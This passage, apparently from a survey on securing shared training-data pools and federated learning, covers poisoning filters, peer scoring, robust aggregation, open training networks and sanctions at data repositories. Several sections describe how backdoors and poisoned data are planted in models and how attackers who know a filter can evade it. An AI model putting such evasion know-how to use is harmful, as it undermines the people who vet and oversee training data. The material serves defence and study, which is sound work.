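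An outlier test flags items that look unlike the rest. For text, a common measure is perplexity. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) applied such a test to poisoned benchmark questions, with false alarms limited to 5%. In one task it caught 2.8% of the poison, less than flagging 5% of the items at random would have caught. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three outlier detectors, all more elaborate, on data from many contributors. In most set-ups the detectors found no poisoned examples.

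Duplicate detection looks for items that are too similar. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near copies, software compares short runs of words, or uses a model to convert each item into a list of numbers and looks for lists that are close together. This can expose a hospital that submits the same scans twice to be paid twice, or an attacker who repeats one phrase in many examples. However, honest radiologists also repeat stock phrases.

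A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to tell poisoned items from clean ones. *RAGuard* (2026) tested one on documents that a chatbot looks up when answering. These documents are not training data, but they raise the same problem.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao et al., 2026) combines several measures to filter data that pairs images with text. One measure compares an image's caption with the captions of the ten most similar images and averages the similarity. A picture of a dog with the caption "ship" scores low because similar pictures have captions about dogs. Other measures count how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and test whether deleting it makes a caption fit better. The filter ranks all items by each measure, identifies those near the top of several rankings, and uses the pattern to set how many to remove.

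Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at how a single example would change a language model. They calculate the derivatives for the model's last layer, which form a large table of numbers, and break the table down into separate directions of change. If p_j is the strength of direction j as a share of the total for the 16 strongest, the score is

H = −(1/log 16) · Σ p_j · log p_j

H is 0 when the whole change lies in one direction and 1 when it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues reason that training on a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while training on a poisoned one must also link the trigger to the bad output, which spreads the change over more directions. They flag the examples with high scores.

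The table compares the results. The false-alarm rates for *RAGuard* follow from the precision and recall it reports.

| Filter | Test data | Poison caught | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Multiple-choice questions | 2.8% | Up to 5% |
| Classifier in *RAGuard* | Two document collections | 23% and 49% | 4% and 26% |
| The rival with the highest recall in Li and colleagues' tests | Images with text, 19 attacks | 46.9% | 23.0% |
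| Li and colleagues' own filter | The same | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues' filter | Questions and answers, 16 set-ups | 100% | 2.8% on data without poison |

### Why good filters still fail

Even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly clean documents when the pool is large and poison is rare. In the *RAGuard* test, half the documents were poisoned, so about 85% of those the classifier flagged in the first collection were poisoned. At the same rates, in a pool of 100 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag 57 poisoned documents and about 4 million clean ones. A reader would have to check some 70,000 flagged documents to find each poisoned one, so the steward of such a pool can realistically only delete everything the filter flags.

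Removing most of the poisoned examples may not stop an attack, either. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the filter removed 91% of them, but the attack then succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 93% before. In 13 of the 19 tests, however, the success rate after filtering was 1% or less. In one of the attacks, removing the same number of examples at random left the success rate above 87%, compared with about 4% after the filter, so the benefit came from removing the right examples.

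The 98.4% figure also comes from datasets with a fair amount of poison. When Li and colleagues varied the amount in one attack, their filter missed the poison at all four shares they tried below 5%. In the pool of 100 million, the poisoned share is 0.00025%. Attackers who knew how the filter worked could also evade it. In one case they reduced its recall to 1%, but their attack then worked only 8% of the time even without a filter. In another they reduced recall to 13%, and the attack succeeded in 16% of tests after filtering, up from about 2%.

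Zhao and colleagues' filter caught every poisoned example, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned, the lowest share they tried, and when the attacker knew the method. But all their attacks made the model add a conspicuous invitation to click on a malicious link, and the filter might do worse against poison that changes answers more subtly. The filter is fast enough for large pools, at 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning sets of up to 5,000 examples.

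Filters can discard honest members' data, and the risk is greatest in mixed pools. On datasets with no poison, Li and colleagues' filter removed 5 to 10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several, as they do in a data pool. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, two older filters that sort examples into clusters removed 21% and 27% of clean data. Li and colleagues warn that a removal doesn't prove that the contributor meant harm, and that uneven removal can change the make-up of what remains. The hospital with the old scanner would be at particular risk of having its data removed.

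Passing a filter is also weak evidence that data is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Training a trial model

Clarke and colleagues found that some poison works only alongside clean data, so a steward can also train a trial model on a batch mixed with data from the pool. It is hard to know which change in the model's behaviour to look for, so *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) searches for it automatically. The program compares text from the model before and after fine-tuning, looking for phrases of up to six words that appear in at least three of the later documents and none of the earlier ones. It detected a planted year in 19 of 27 cases and a planted animal in 13 of 27. The researchers adjusted the method after looking at its false alarms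 on their clean models, so results from those models can't show how often it would raise false alarms elsewhere.

This approach can find patterns that no single document reveals. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report a method that identifies a hidden trait spread across a whole dataset. They tested it on data for which they had both a poisoned and a clean version, but a steward seldom has both.

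### Scoring each member against the others

Filters screen for bad items, but a steward who pays for data also wants members to earn more by being honest than by fabricating data. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues score each member by how well its data predict the other members' data, because nobody has a complete set of true records to compare a submission with.

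In the simplest version, each record is one number, such as the diameter of a tumour. To score hospital A, the steward takes these steps:

1. Put the other nine hospitals' records together, draw one at random and set it aside. Suppose it is a tumour of 14 mm.
2. Calculate what share of the remaining records are 14 mm or smaller, say 62%.
3. Make the best possible guess at that share from hospital A's records and a publicly known prior, which is a statement of how likely each pattern of sizes seemed before anyone sent data. Suppose the guess is 55%.
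4. Square the difference to get hospital A's loss, here (0.55 − 0.62)² = 0.0049. A lower loss earns a larger reward.

The first of the rule's two properties is that truth-telling is an equilibrium. If the other members are honest, no member can expect to lower its loss by changing its data. The steward already makes the best guess that hospital A's real records allow, so if the hospital alters them, the steward's new guess can't be better on average.

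A member with more real data also expects a lower loss, as long as another record would still teach the steward something. An honest member's expected loss is at most

¼ · (1/own + 1/others)

where "own" is its number of records and "others" is the number in the comparison set. The ¼ arises because a share estimated from n random records has an average squared error of at most 1/(4n). With 900 records from others, the limit is about 0.025 for a hospital with 10 records of its own and 0.0028 for one with 100. Since the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the steward can base payments on it without exceeding a fixed budget.

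For images and text, another model first converts each item into several hundred numbers, and the steward averages the loss over them. Because a prior is hard to write down for data such as scans, Clinton and colleagues also offer a version without one, in which the steward mixes some of the other members' records with hospital A's and compares that mixture with the rest. Honesty is then only approximately the best strategy. If hospital A has 100 records and the steward adds 400 and keeps 500 for comparison, lying can reduce its expected loss by at most 0.001. That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an honest member's expected loss is itself at most 0.001 and no loss can fall below zero.

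### Tests with fabricated data

Clinton and colleagues tested the version without a prior on questions about articles and on photographs of flowers. In each test, one member doubled the size of its submission by adding fakes that a generative model had made from its real data, while the others were honest.

| Real items the member held | Average loss when honest | Average loss with fakes added |
|---|---|---|
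| 500 sentences | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 2,500 sentences | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 photographs | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

Fabrication therefore raised the loss in every case. Three standard statistical comparisons also penalised these fakes, so the experiments don't show that the new score is needed for text or images. In a simulation with yes-or-no data, however, each of the standard comparisons rewarded at least one kind of fabrication, while the new score rewarded neither of the two kinds tested.

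The model that wrote the fake sentences had only about a billion parameters, and current models write far more convincing text. Better generators could also affect the theory, because the proof assumes that a member knows nothing about the population beyond the public prior and its own records. A hospital with a generator trained on many thousands of scans from elsewhere has more information than that, and its fakes might improve its score.

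### Collusion and honest outliers

The score relies on the other members being honest, because it measures only agreement with them. Suppose six of ten equal-sized hospitals submit fake records based on the same invented pattern. An honest hospital is then compared with six colluders and three honest hospitals, and a colluder with five colluders and four honest hospitals. Ignoring chance variation, the honest hospital's guess is off by 6/9 of the gap between the real and invented patterns, and the colluder's by 4/9. Because the loss squares these errors, the honest hospital's loss is 2.25 times as large. With five colluders the two losses are equal, and with four the honest hospitals do better.

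A single hospital that sends fake records can't gain in this way, however many it sends, because the steward compares its records only with the other hospitals' honest ones. It can still raise the honest hospitals' losses. A limit on each member's share of the comparison set would reduce those losses, but it would not stop one person with many accounts in an open collection from acting as a group of colluders.

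The score also assumes that all members draw their data from the same population, but the patients of a children's hospital or a clinic in a mining town come from a different one. If such a hospital's guesses are typically off by 20 percentage points because its patients differ, its loss is about 0.04, however many real scans it sends. An ordinary hospital with ten scans would expect a smaller loss. Paying by this score would therefore give the least to the hospital with the most unusual patients, even though its data may be the most useful for training the model.

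The steward could compare children's hospitals only with one another, but a smaller group is easier for colluders to dominate. Members could also declare how their patients differ before anyone calculates a score. The steward could then check the claim against public statistics or by visiting the hospital.

Peer scoring is a defence against people who fabricate data for profit, but it does little to stop the hostile hospital. If 250 of its 10,000 scans are poisoned and the rest are genuine, the poison can shift any measured share by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds roughly 0.0006 to the loss. Ordinary differences between hospitals would often add more. Even if the score did reveal the poison, losing part of a payment wouldn't deter someone whose aim is to spoil the model.

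### What clinical trials have learned from comparing sites

Clinical trials have compared hospitals in this way for years, though more to decide which to investigate than which to pay. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* notes that American and European drug regulators recommend the practice. Software analyses the data from every hospital in a trial at regular intervals, often monthly, and raises an alert when one hospital's data differ too much from the rest. According to *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, the trial's staff then either close the alert or investigate further.

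Human review matters because many alerts have innocent causes. *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring* warns that differences between patients can explain odd results and that running many tests produces false alarms. If the software runs 100 independent tests on an honest hospital's data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will raise about five. Real problems are often unintentional too. *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials* lists badly calibrated devices and misread protocols among the common causes of error.

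Fabricated patients can also look too normal. In *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, researchers planted invented patients whose measurements were all close to the average, as someone making up data might do. Their programs caught some but missed others, partly because a hospital had too few fakes. A steward who rewards similarity to other members should therefore also look for records that vary suspiciously little.

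*Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports on methods for identifying problem sites. Several reports described methods that separated problem sites from the rest well on more than one measure, but each of these reports was unclear or had another measure that was low or missing. Most of the evaluations gave little information on whether the software's alerts pointed to meaningful problems. On this evidence, peer comparison is a reasonable way to choose which hospital to audit next, but a poor basis for expelling one.

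### Measuring what each contribution adds

Data valuation estimates how much a member's data improves the model. The usual measure is again the Shapley value, which takes a lot of computation. For ten hospitals, training a model on every possible group would take about six weeks on one machine at an hour per model. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) timed a direct calculation on a simpler problem that needed no training. As the number of participants grew, the time rose from 0.3 seconds to 14 and then to 559. A specialised method took about a hundredth of a second in the last case, but it relies on the structure of that problem.

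Members can also inflate their scores by submitting copies of their own data. Suppose two hospitals have interchangeable data. Either dataset raises accuracy by 20 points, and adding the other raises it no further, so each hospital's Shapley value is 10 points. If one hospital registers a second company and submits a copy of its data under that name, each of the three members gets 6.7 points, and the hospital with two names collects 13.3. With nine names, it would collect 18 of the 20 points.

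*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a related trick in which a supplier splits its data among several shell companies without copying any of it. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that members can also exaggerate how much their data add without using false names, and proposes a modified measure, Truth-Shapley, to prevent this.

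*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) suggests treating copies and very similar versions as a single unit, so that contributors earn nothing extra by adding names. The steward then has to decide how similar contributions must be to count as one unit. If the limit is loose, two honest hospitals that see much the same patients could have to share one payment.

A high value doesn't make a contribution safe. The hostile hospital's genuine scans improve the model, and its marked ones do little harm on a test set where no scan carries the mark. The value of its contribution could well be positive, and the steward might pay the hospital for data that plants a backdoor.

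Valuation is more helpful than peer scoring for the hospital with unusual patients. Peer scoring penalizes it for differing from the others, but its data may raise the model's accuracy on cases that no other member covers. If a hospital has a poor peer score but a high valuation, the steward has some reason to think it is honest. This works only if the test set includes such patients, and the suspected hospital may be the only one that can supply them. Outside radiologists should therefore label those test scans from the original files.

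## Guarding a federated pool whose data no one can inspect

In federated training, scans never leave the hospitals, so outside radiologists can't recheck the labels. The steward has to judge each member by the changes it proposes to the model.

### What the steward sees in one round

Suppose the ten hospitals train their model this way. In each round, every hospital trains the current model on its own scans and returns an update, a list of how much it would change each weight. The server combines the ten lists, so the weights x become

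x + F(V₁, V₂, …, V₁₀)

where Vᵢ is the update from hospital i and F is the rule for combining them.

If the model has a million weights, the steward receives ten lists of a million numbers and knows who sent each one. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that nobody but the member can easily check whether its update was computed from real data.

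### Replacing the average

F, the rule for combining members' updates, is usually an average, which one member can easily distort. If nine hospitals propose changing a model weight by 1 and a hostile hospital proposes 101, the average is 11, while the median, or middle value, is still 1. A hostile hospital that knows the other updates can also set the average exactly, for example by sending −59 to make it −5. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a hostile member can do this with any weighted average that gives its update some weight.

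Researchers call members that may send anything at all "Byzantine", and rules that limit their influence robust aggregation. Three rules are common:

- The median takes the middle value for each weight separately. It tolerates any hostile minority, so up to four of the ten hospitals.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest few values for each weight and averages the rest. The steward has to drop at least as many from each end as there are hostile members. If two hospitals send 101 and the steward drops only one value from each end, the result is 13.5.
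- Krum compares whole updates. If the steward expects up to f hostile members among n, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the lowest total. It needs 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates three of ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that tolerates four.

Krum ignores distant updates because two colluders could otherwise get a malicious update selected. One would send an extreme update to drag the group's centre far away, and the other would send an update at the new centre, which would then have the lowest total distance to the others.

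Krum tolerates bad updates only in a limited sense. Its proof shows that the chosen update points, on average, in roughly the right direction, provided that honest members draw their data from the same population and their updates don't scatter too widely. Hospitals with different patients may well break both assumptions.

### When honest members disagree

If six honest hospitals propose +1 for a weight and five propose −1, the average is about 0.09, but the median is 1, the same as it would be without the five. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the damage on pictures of handwritten digits. The table gives the finished model's accuracy.

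| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Different data, no attack | Different data, one fifth copycats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which averaging reached 93.2% when members had similar data. Five of the 25 members were hostile and repeated one honest member's updates, so that member's data counted six times. A steward can't filter out such updates by their content, because it is genuine. Krum and the median did much worse than the plain average they were meant to improve on.

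Centred clipping did better because it keeps everyone's contribution. The server starts with a guess at the average, moves any update beyond a set distance from that guess back to that distance, and then averages the results. With a guess of 0 and a limit of 2, the hostile hospital's update of 101 counts as 2, and the average is 1.1.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi also propose bucketing, in which the server averages updates in small random groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. The group averages resemble one another more than individual updates do, but a single hostile member can spoil its whole group. If the ten hospitals form five pairs, three hostile ones could spoil three of the five averages. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that groups of size s can multiply the hostile share by s. Its method averages each update with its nearest neighbours, and in its tests this estimated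 the average of the honest updates more closely than bucketing did.

Some error is unavoidable under any rule. Suppose nine hospitals send 0, one sends 10, and the steward knows only that at most one is hostile. The right answer is the average of the honest hospitals' values, which is 1 if the tenth hospital is honest and 0 if it is hostile. The steward sees the same ten numbers either way, so any answer it picks will be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

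Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove lower bounds for training as a whole. In the worst case, the squared error can't fall below some constant times

δ·ζ²

where δ is the hostile share and ζ² is the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. In the example with an honest tenth hospital, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 9, so the product is 0.9, and the smallest possible squared error is 0.25. More rounds of training don't remove this error. It does disappear if one model can fit every hospital's data almost perfectly, because all the honest updates then shrink towards zero as training goes on.

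Robust aggregation therefore poses the same risk as filters and peer scores to the hospital with the old scanner, whose honest data the steward may discard for being unusual.

### Backdoors inside ordinary updates

Instead of sending 101, the hostile hospital can train normally on its genuine scans and add 250 marked ones. Large networks use the same weights for many features, and honest updates already differ on those weights, so the hostile hospital can keep its changes within the normal range. The median would remove the backdoor if the model had a separate weight for the mark, because the other nine hospitals would leave that weight unchanged.

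Poisoning can also work slowly. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi describe earlier attacks that add a small bias in the same direction every round, which is hard to notice in any one round but builds up over many. The researchers' own guarantees cover the model's overall accuracy, and they call backdoors among members with different data an open problem.

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) cites a 2024 result that robust rules can do even worse than averaging against attackers who only mislabel their data. Robust rules are therefore best at stopping crude sabotage and broken software, and they offer little to a steward who is mainly worried about a hidden trigger.

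### Hiding updates from the steward

All these rules require the steward to see each update, but *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that updates can leak information about the data used to compute them. Hospitals may therefore want to hide their updates even from the steward.

Secure aggregation lets hospitals give a server the sum of their model updates without revealing any individual update. Suppose hospitals A and B both want to change a weight by 1. They privately agree on a random number, say 37. A adds it and sends 38, while B subtracts it and sends −36. The server can't work out either hospital's change from these numbers, but their sum is still 2. Every pair of hospitals does the same for every weight, so the server can recover only the totals. If a hospital drops out partway through, the others help the server reconstruct the missing random numbers.

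The same masking protects the hostile hospital. When it sends 101, the server sees only the total, 110. That may look suspicious, but the server can't calculate a median or identify the hospital responsible. Onobhayedo and Oamen point out that the hospitals can't check the server either, because secure aggregation doesn't prove that the total is correct. The server could, for example, leave a hospital out.

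Several compromises are possible:

- The hospitals can mask their updates within small groups, and the steward can take the median of the group totals. With five pairs, four totals are 2 and one is 102, so the median is right. But a steward who finds out one hospital's update can then work out its partner's. Larger groups hide members better and leave fewer totals to compare.
- Each hospital can attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is below a size limit. This stops the 101 but can't show that a small update is honest.
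- Each hospital can send its update openly after adding random noise. The steward can then use any rule, but the noise makes honest updates differ more, which raises the unavoidable error. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* warns that noise a small model can tolerate may badly degrade one with billions of weights.

Onobhayedo and Oamen go further and propose that the server prove it applied the agreed filtering rule to the hidden updates. Nobody has built this design. Ten hospitals that already have contracts with one another would probably find it simpler to let a trusted steward see the updates but forbid it to keep them.

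### Updates without training

A member that wants the model without doing the work can return the weights it received. If nine hospitals each send an update of 1 and the free rider sends 0, the average is 0.9, so training slows a little and everyone still gets the model. The steward can easily spot an update of exactly zero, so a more careful free rider adds random noise. It can also resend the previous round's overall change, which every member can work out by comparing two successive models.

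The steward can apply each update separately and see whether the model improves on a set of test scans. Random noise usually fails this test, but a copy of last round's change may pass, especially early in training, when the model is still moving in much the same direction from round to round.

The steward can run a stronger check by giving each member some examples that nobody else has and testing whether that member's update improves the model most on those examples. But a free-riding hospital could train on the steward's examples and ignore its own scans, so passing the check proves only that it did some training. Secure aggregation rules out all these checks on individual members because it hides their separate updates.

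### Hospital federations

Medical federations can rely on knowing who their members are. FeTS, which trained a model to outline brain tumours, had 71 sites. Among identifiable hospitals, wrong labels and badly converted files are more likely than sabotage. Robust aggregation is poorly suited to these errors because it can't distinguish a hospital with bad labels from one with unusual patients.

The steward can send each hospital a program that checks its scans. The hospital runs the program and reports only which checks failed. The steward can also ask each hospital to test the shared model on its own labelled scans. If the model does well at 70 sites and badly at one, somebody at that one site should look at the files. Both methods depend on honest reporting by the hospitals, so they suit careless members but not hostile ones.

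### Paying strangers to train a language model

Some networks let anyone join. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which unvetted participants trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds and received digital tokens in return. The scoring system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work.

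In Gauntlet, participants supply computing power and train on a public dataset. A scorer, called a validator, can therefore test their work on the same kind of text, which a hospital steward can't do without scans of its own. Each round has several steps:

1. Participants train and upload their updates within a short time window.
2. The validator picks five participants at random and measures how much each update Δ lowers the model's error L on a random sample of text: L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ), where θ is the current model and β is a small step.
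3. It ranks the five and adjusts their long-term ratings, because scores from a single round are very noisy.
4. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that participant alone. Someone who copies another participant's update will usually do no better on their own assigned text than on random text, and their score drifts towards zero.
5. It scales the 15 top-rated participants' updates to the same size, so that nobody can dominate by sending huge numbers, and combines them.

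Quicker checks cover more participants. Each time a participant fails one, for instance by uploading late, the validator cuts part of their score by a quarter. Payment rises with the square of the gap between a participant's final score and the lowest one. This is meant to make ten processors earn more working as one participant than registered under separate names.

The finished model came within half a point of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests. The comparison is loose because Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that participants had used 100 to 200 billion tokens of text, against 120 billion for the conventional model. They acknowledge that the system may miss some malicious behaviour and that a single bad update can do damage before the sender's rating falls. For example, an update that lowers the error and also plants a backdoor would probably still earn its sender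 reward tokens, because random text is unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger.

### Who gets the tokens

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined nearly two years of payments across all 64 Bittensor subnets, which are separate markets with their own tasks and scoring. They compared payments with performance scores and with stake, the tokens a participant has locked up in the network. In most subnets, rewards for the participants who do the work correlated more strongly with stake (about 0.5 to 0.8) than with performance (0.1 to 0.3). For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.8 to 0.95.

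These figures don't show that Gauntlet paid the wrong people. They end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed its payment rules, and they combine subnets with very different tasks. The performance score also reflects validators' opinions, which may be a poor measure of quality. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Still, their results are a reason to check who receives the tokens before accepting that a network pays for quality.

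Open networks require stake because accounts are free. Li and Dahmani (2023), in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, prove that if anyone can create validators for free, an attacker can satisfy any rule that only counts validators. Requiring stake makes false identities expensive, but it gives power to whoever has the most tokens. In Gauntlet, the validator with the highest stake supplies the list of updates that go into the model. Lui and Sun found that in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority of the stake.

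### Larger runs in 2026

Gauntlet has since worked at a much larger scale. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, with a cap of 20. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) called the model a little old-fashioned for 2026.

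The run shows that strangers can train a large model together. It is weaker evidence that they can do so securely, because the report doesn't test a deliberate backdoor. Few people could afford to join, since each participant needed at least eight high-end processors, which Cruz says in *Orion-100B* cost about $50 an hour.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into stages, so that a participant needs only one consumer graphics card. Contributors ran 330 machines over 40 days, and the network kept running despite 607 departures. A central gatekeeper restricts entry by checking that each machine runs unmodified software and then issuing a short-lived credential. The operator expels a member by declining to renew it. Because the network combines contributors' weights by averaging them, it depends largely on the gatekeeper to keep attackers out.

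Cruz's own company, Macrocosmos, opened a 15-billion-parameter run to everyone in June 2025, and the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. Its later Orion-100B run was larger than Covenant-72B, but it used 48 rented processors in five data centres and didn't admit untrusted members. The company stopped that run because of cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to produce a useful model of that size.

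Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a supposedly decentralised network and cutting off the company's token payments, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves, who co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper, replied that he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his own tokens. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he did not answer the claim that he controls the three-person group in charge of upgrades. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right, but the dispute shows that a scoring formula does not determine who can change the rules.

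The same subnet then switched to a contest between whole models, which Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I* describes. From June to August 2026, participants took the current best model, trained it further however they liked and submitted the result. The submitted model replaced the current best if it had a clearly lower error on the same samples of text. Submitted models won 203 of 2,163 contests.

The contest makes free riding difficult, because an unchanged copy can't win. But participants chose their own training data, and the model's documentation doesn't identify any of it. Each new champion also became the starting point for the next round of challengers, so a backdoor in an early winner could have passed to later ones without showing up in the error scores.

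## What happens to members who break the rules

Gauntlet's repeated cuts to a participant's score are an automatic version of Ostrom's graduated sanctions. After five failed checks, 24% of the affected part of the score remains. Stewards of genomic and medical data have people choose the penalty, and some have published these decisions. Nearly all of the published decisions concern users who misused data rather than contributors who supplied bad data.

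### Why the first penalty is small

Ostrom points out that a small fine shows somebody is watching. Starting with a small penalty also makes sense statistically, because a first offence is weak evidence of the offender's intentions.

Suppose 2% of a pool's members are saboteurs who send a bad batch every time, and the other 98% send one by mistake 10% of the time. After k bad batches in a row, the probability that a member is a saboteur is

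0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 · 0.1ᵏ)

The probability that a member is a saboteur is 17% after one bad batch, 67% after two and 95% after three. A steward who expelled members after the first bad batch would lose about five honest members for every saboteur removed. Waiting for the third would reduce that to about one honest member for every 20 saboteurs.

The calculation assumes that honest mistakes are independent, but every batch from the hospital with the old scanner is grainy, so the hospital would look guiltier with each delivery. A repeated fault should therefore count against a member only if the steward has explained it and the member could have fixed it.

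### Eleven years of violations at dbGaP

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* lists the 38 violations NIH identified between 2007 and July 2018 and its response to each.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suspensions for a fixed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data submission | 7 | An investigator deposits data from people who had not agreed to broad sharing | None |
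| Research use or access | 24 | A user does research that the approved request did not describe | 11, of one to six months |
| Data security | 2 | A software bug records a refusal as an approval | None |
| Publication embargo | 5 | A user publishes before the depositors' head start has ended | 3, of six months each |

More serious offences mostly led to longer suspensions. A user who emailed unencrypted data to other approved users lost access for one month. Another lost it for two months after putting data on a cloud service that the rules did not yet allow, although no unauthorised person had seen the data. Research outside the approved request usually led to a three-month suspension, or six months if it also broke the limits attached to the dataset. All 14 suspended users could apply again afterwards. The list includes no permanent bans and no one identified as a repeat offender, so it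 is evidence only about the milder penalties.

NIH also imposed six-month suspensions for publishing before an embargo ended, even though embargo violations do not affect the protection of research participants, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Some of NIH's longest suspensions therefore protected contributors' chance to publish first. After one early publication, NIH placed an editorial about the embargo in the same journal. That fits Ostrom's idea that penalties give information, since other users learned that NIH had noticed the violation.

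NIH was more lenient with contributors. When one investigator deposited data from 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing, 64 approved users who had followed the rules had to destroy their copies and every analysis based on them. The investigator's institution wrote new procedures, and nobody was suspended.

All seven submission cases involved consent, identifiers or access. In one, NIH discovered that public microbial data still contained enough human DNA to reconstruct human sequences, which made the contamination a privacy breach. None of the 38 cases involved wrong diagnoses, fabricated records or poisoning, so they don't show how NIH would treat a saboteur.

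About ten of the cases were NIH's own mistakes, such as swapping the restrictions on two datasets. NIH corrected its software or procedures and listed these errors alongside everyone else's. Users are probably more willing to accept penalties from a steward that corrects and reports its own mistakes.

NIH's treatment of people who reported themselves was less encouraging. One user realised that their research had gone beyond the approved request, reported it, and was suspended for three months, the usual penalty for that offence. Another reported within 24 hours that three unapproved people had downloaded data from a sharing site, and was suspended for six months.

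Such penalties can make hiding a breach the better choice. Suppose NIH would discover one in ten hidden breaches and suspends offenders for six months, even if they report themselves. Someone who keeps quiet then faces an average suspension of 0.6 months, compared with six for someone who reports. A steward that discovers few breaches by itself therefore has to be lenient with people who come forward.

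### Violations that nobody reports

NIH seems to have moved in this direction. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 40 later violations involving NIH's genomic repositories. It found in *Human Genomic Data* (2025) that NIH often imposed no penalty on researchers who reported their own violations and quickly corrected them.

| | 2007 to July 2018 | July 2018 to May 2024 |
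|---|---|---|
| Confirmed violations | 38 | 40 |
| Main types | Research use or access (24) | No citation of the NIH database (10), research outside the approved request (7), security breaches (7) |
| How they came to light | Often not recorded; some through users, depositors or an audit | Reviews of researchers' progress updates, self-reports and whistleblowers |
| Penalties | 14 suspensions for fixed periods | Penalties in 8 cases, such as suspension or a required plan to fix the problem; 9 cases still under investigation in September 2024 |

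NIH puts the earlier violations at 0.1% of its 42,292 approved requests, but that includes only the violations it learned of, and the true rate could be much higher. In the 2023 fiscal year alone, NIH approved roughly 78% of about 47,200 requests for restricted data, which is close to the total approved in the first eleven years. Yet it was confirming only about seven violations a year, up from between three and four. The two sets of figures may not count requests in the same way, but unless researchers have become far more careful, NIH is probably missing a larger share of violations than before.

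GAO found that NIH had no procedures for monitoring compliance comprehensively. Institutions certify that they meet the security rules, and NIH checks whether they have encrypted the data or locked up the servers only when it suspects an incident. NIH officials said that the volume of research made comprehensive reviews difficult. GAO replied that NIH could make more use of its existing annual reviews, and NIH accepted the recommendation.

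All of Us, an NIH programme that is collecting health data from over a million Americans, keeps the data on a cloud platform, audits users at random and gets an automatic alert when somebody moves a large amount of data. These checks make misuse more likely to be discovered. For someone weighing the risk of misusing data, doubling the chance of discovery deters about as much as doubling the penalty, and it does so without increasing the penalty for people who make one mistake and report it.

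NIH's terms, in force since January 2025, require users to report a violation within 24 hours and to send a detailed account within three working days of that report. NIH can suspend or revoke access to all its controlled genomic data at once. Repeated violations can also lead to measures against the user's institution.

### UK Biobank records for sale

UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download copies that omitted names and addresses, under a contract that banned sharing and required them to delete the data when their project ended. In 2024 it moved nearly all new work to an online platform, where researchers could analyse participants' records but were not allowed to download them. They could still download files of their results, and UK Biobank had no system for checking whether those files contained participants' records.

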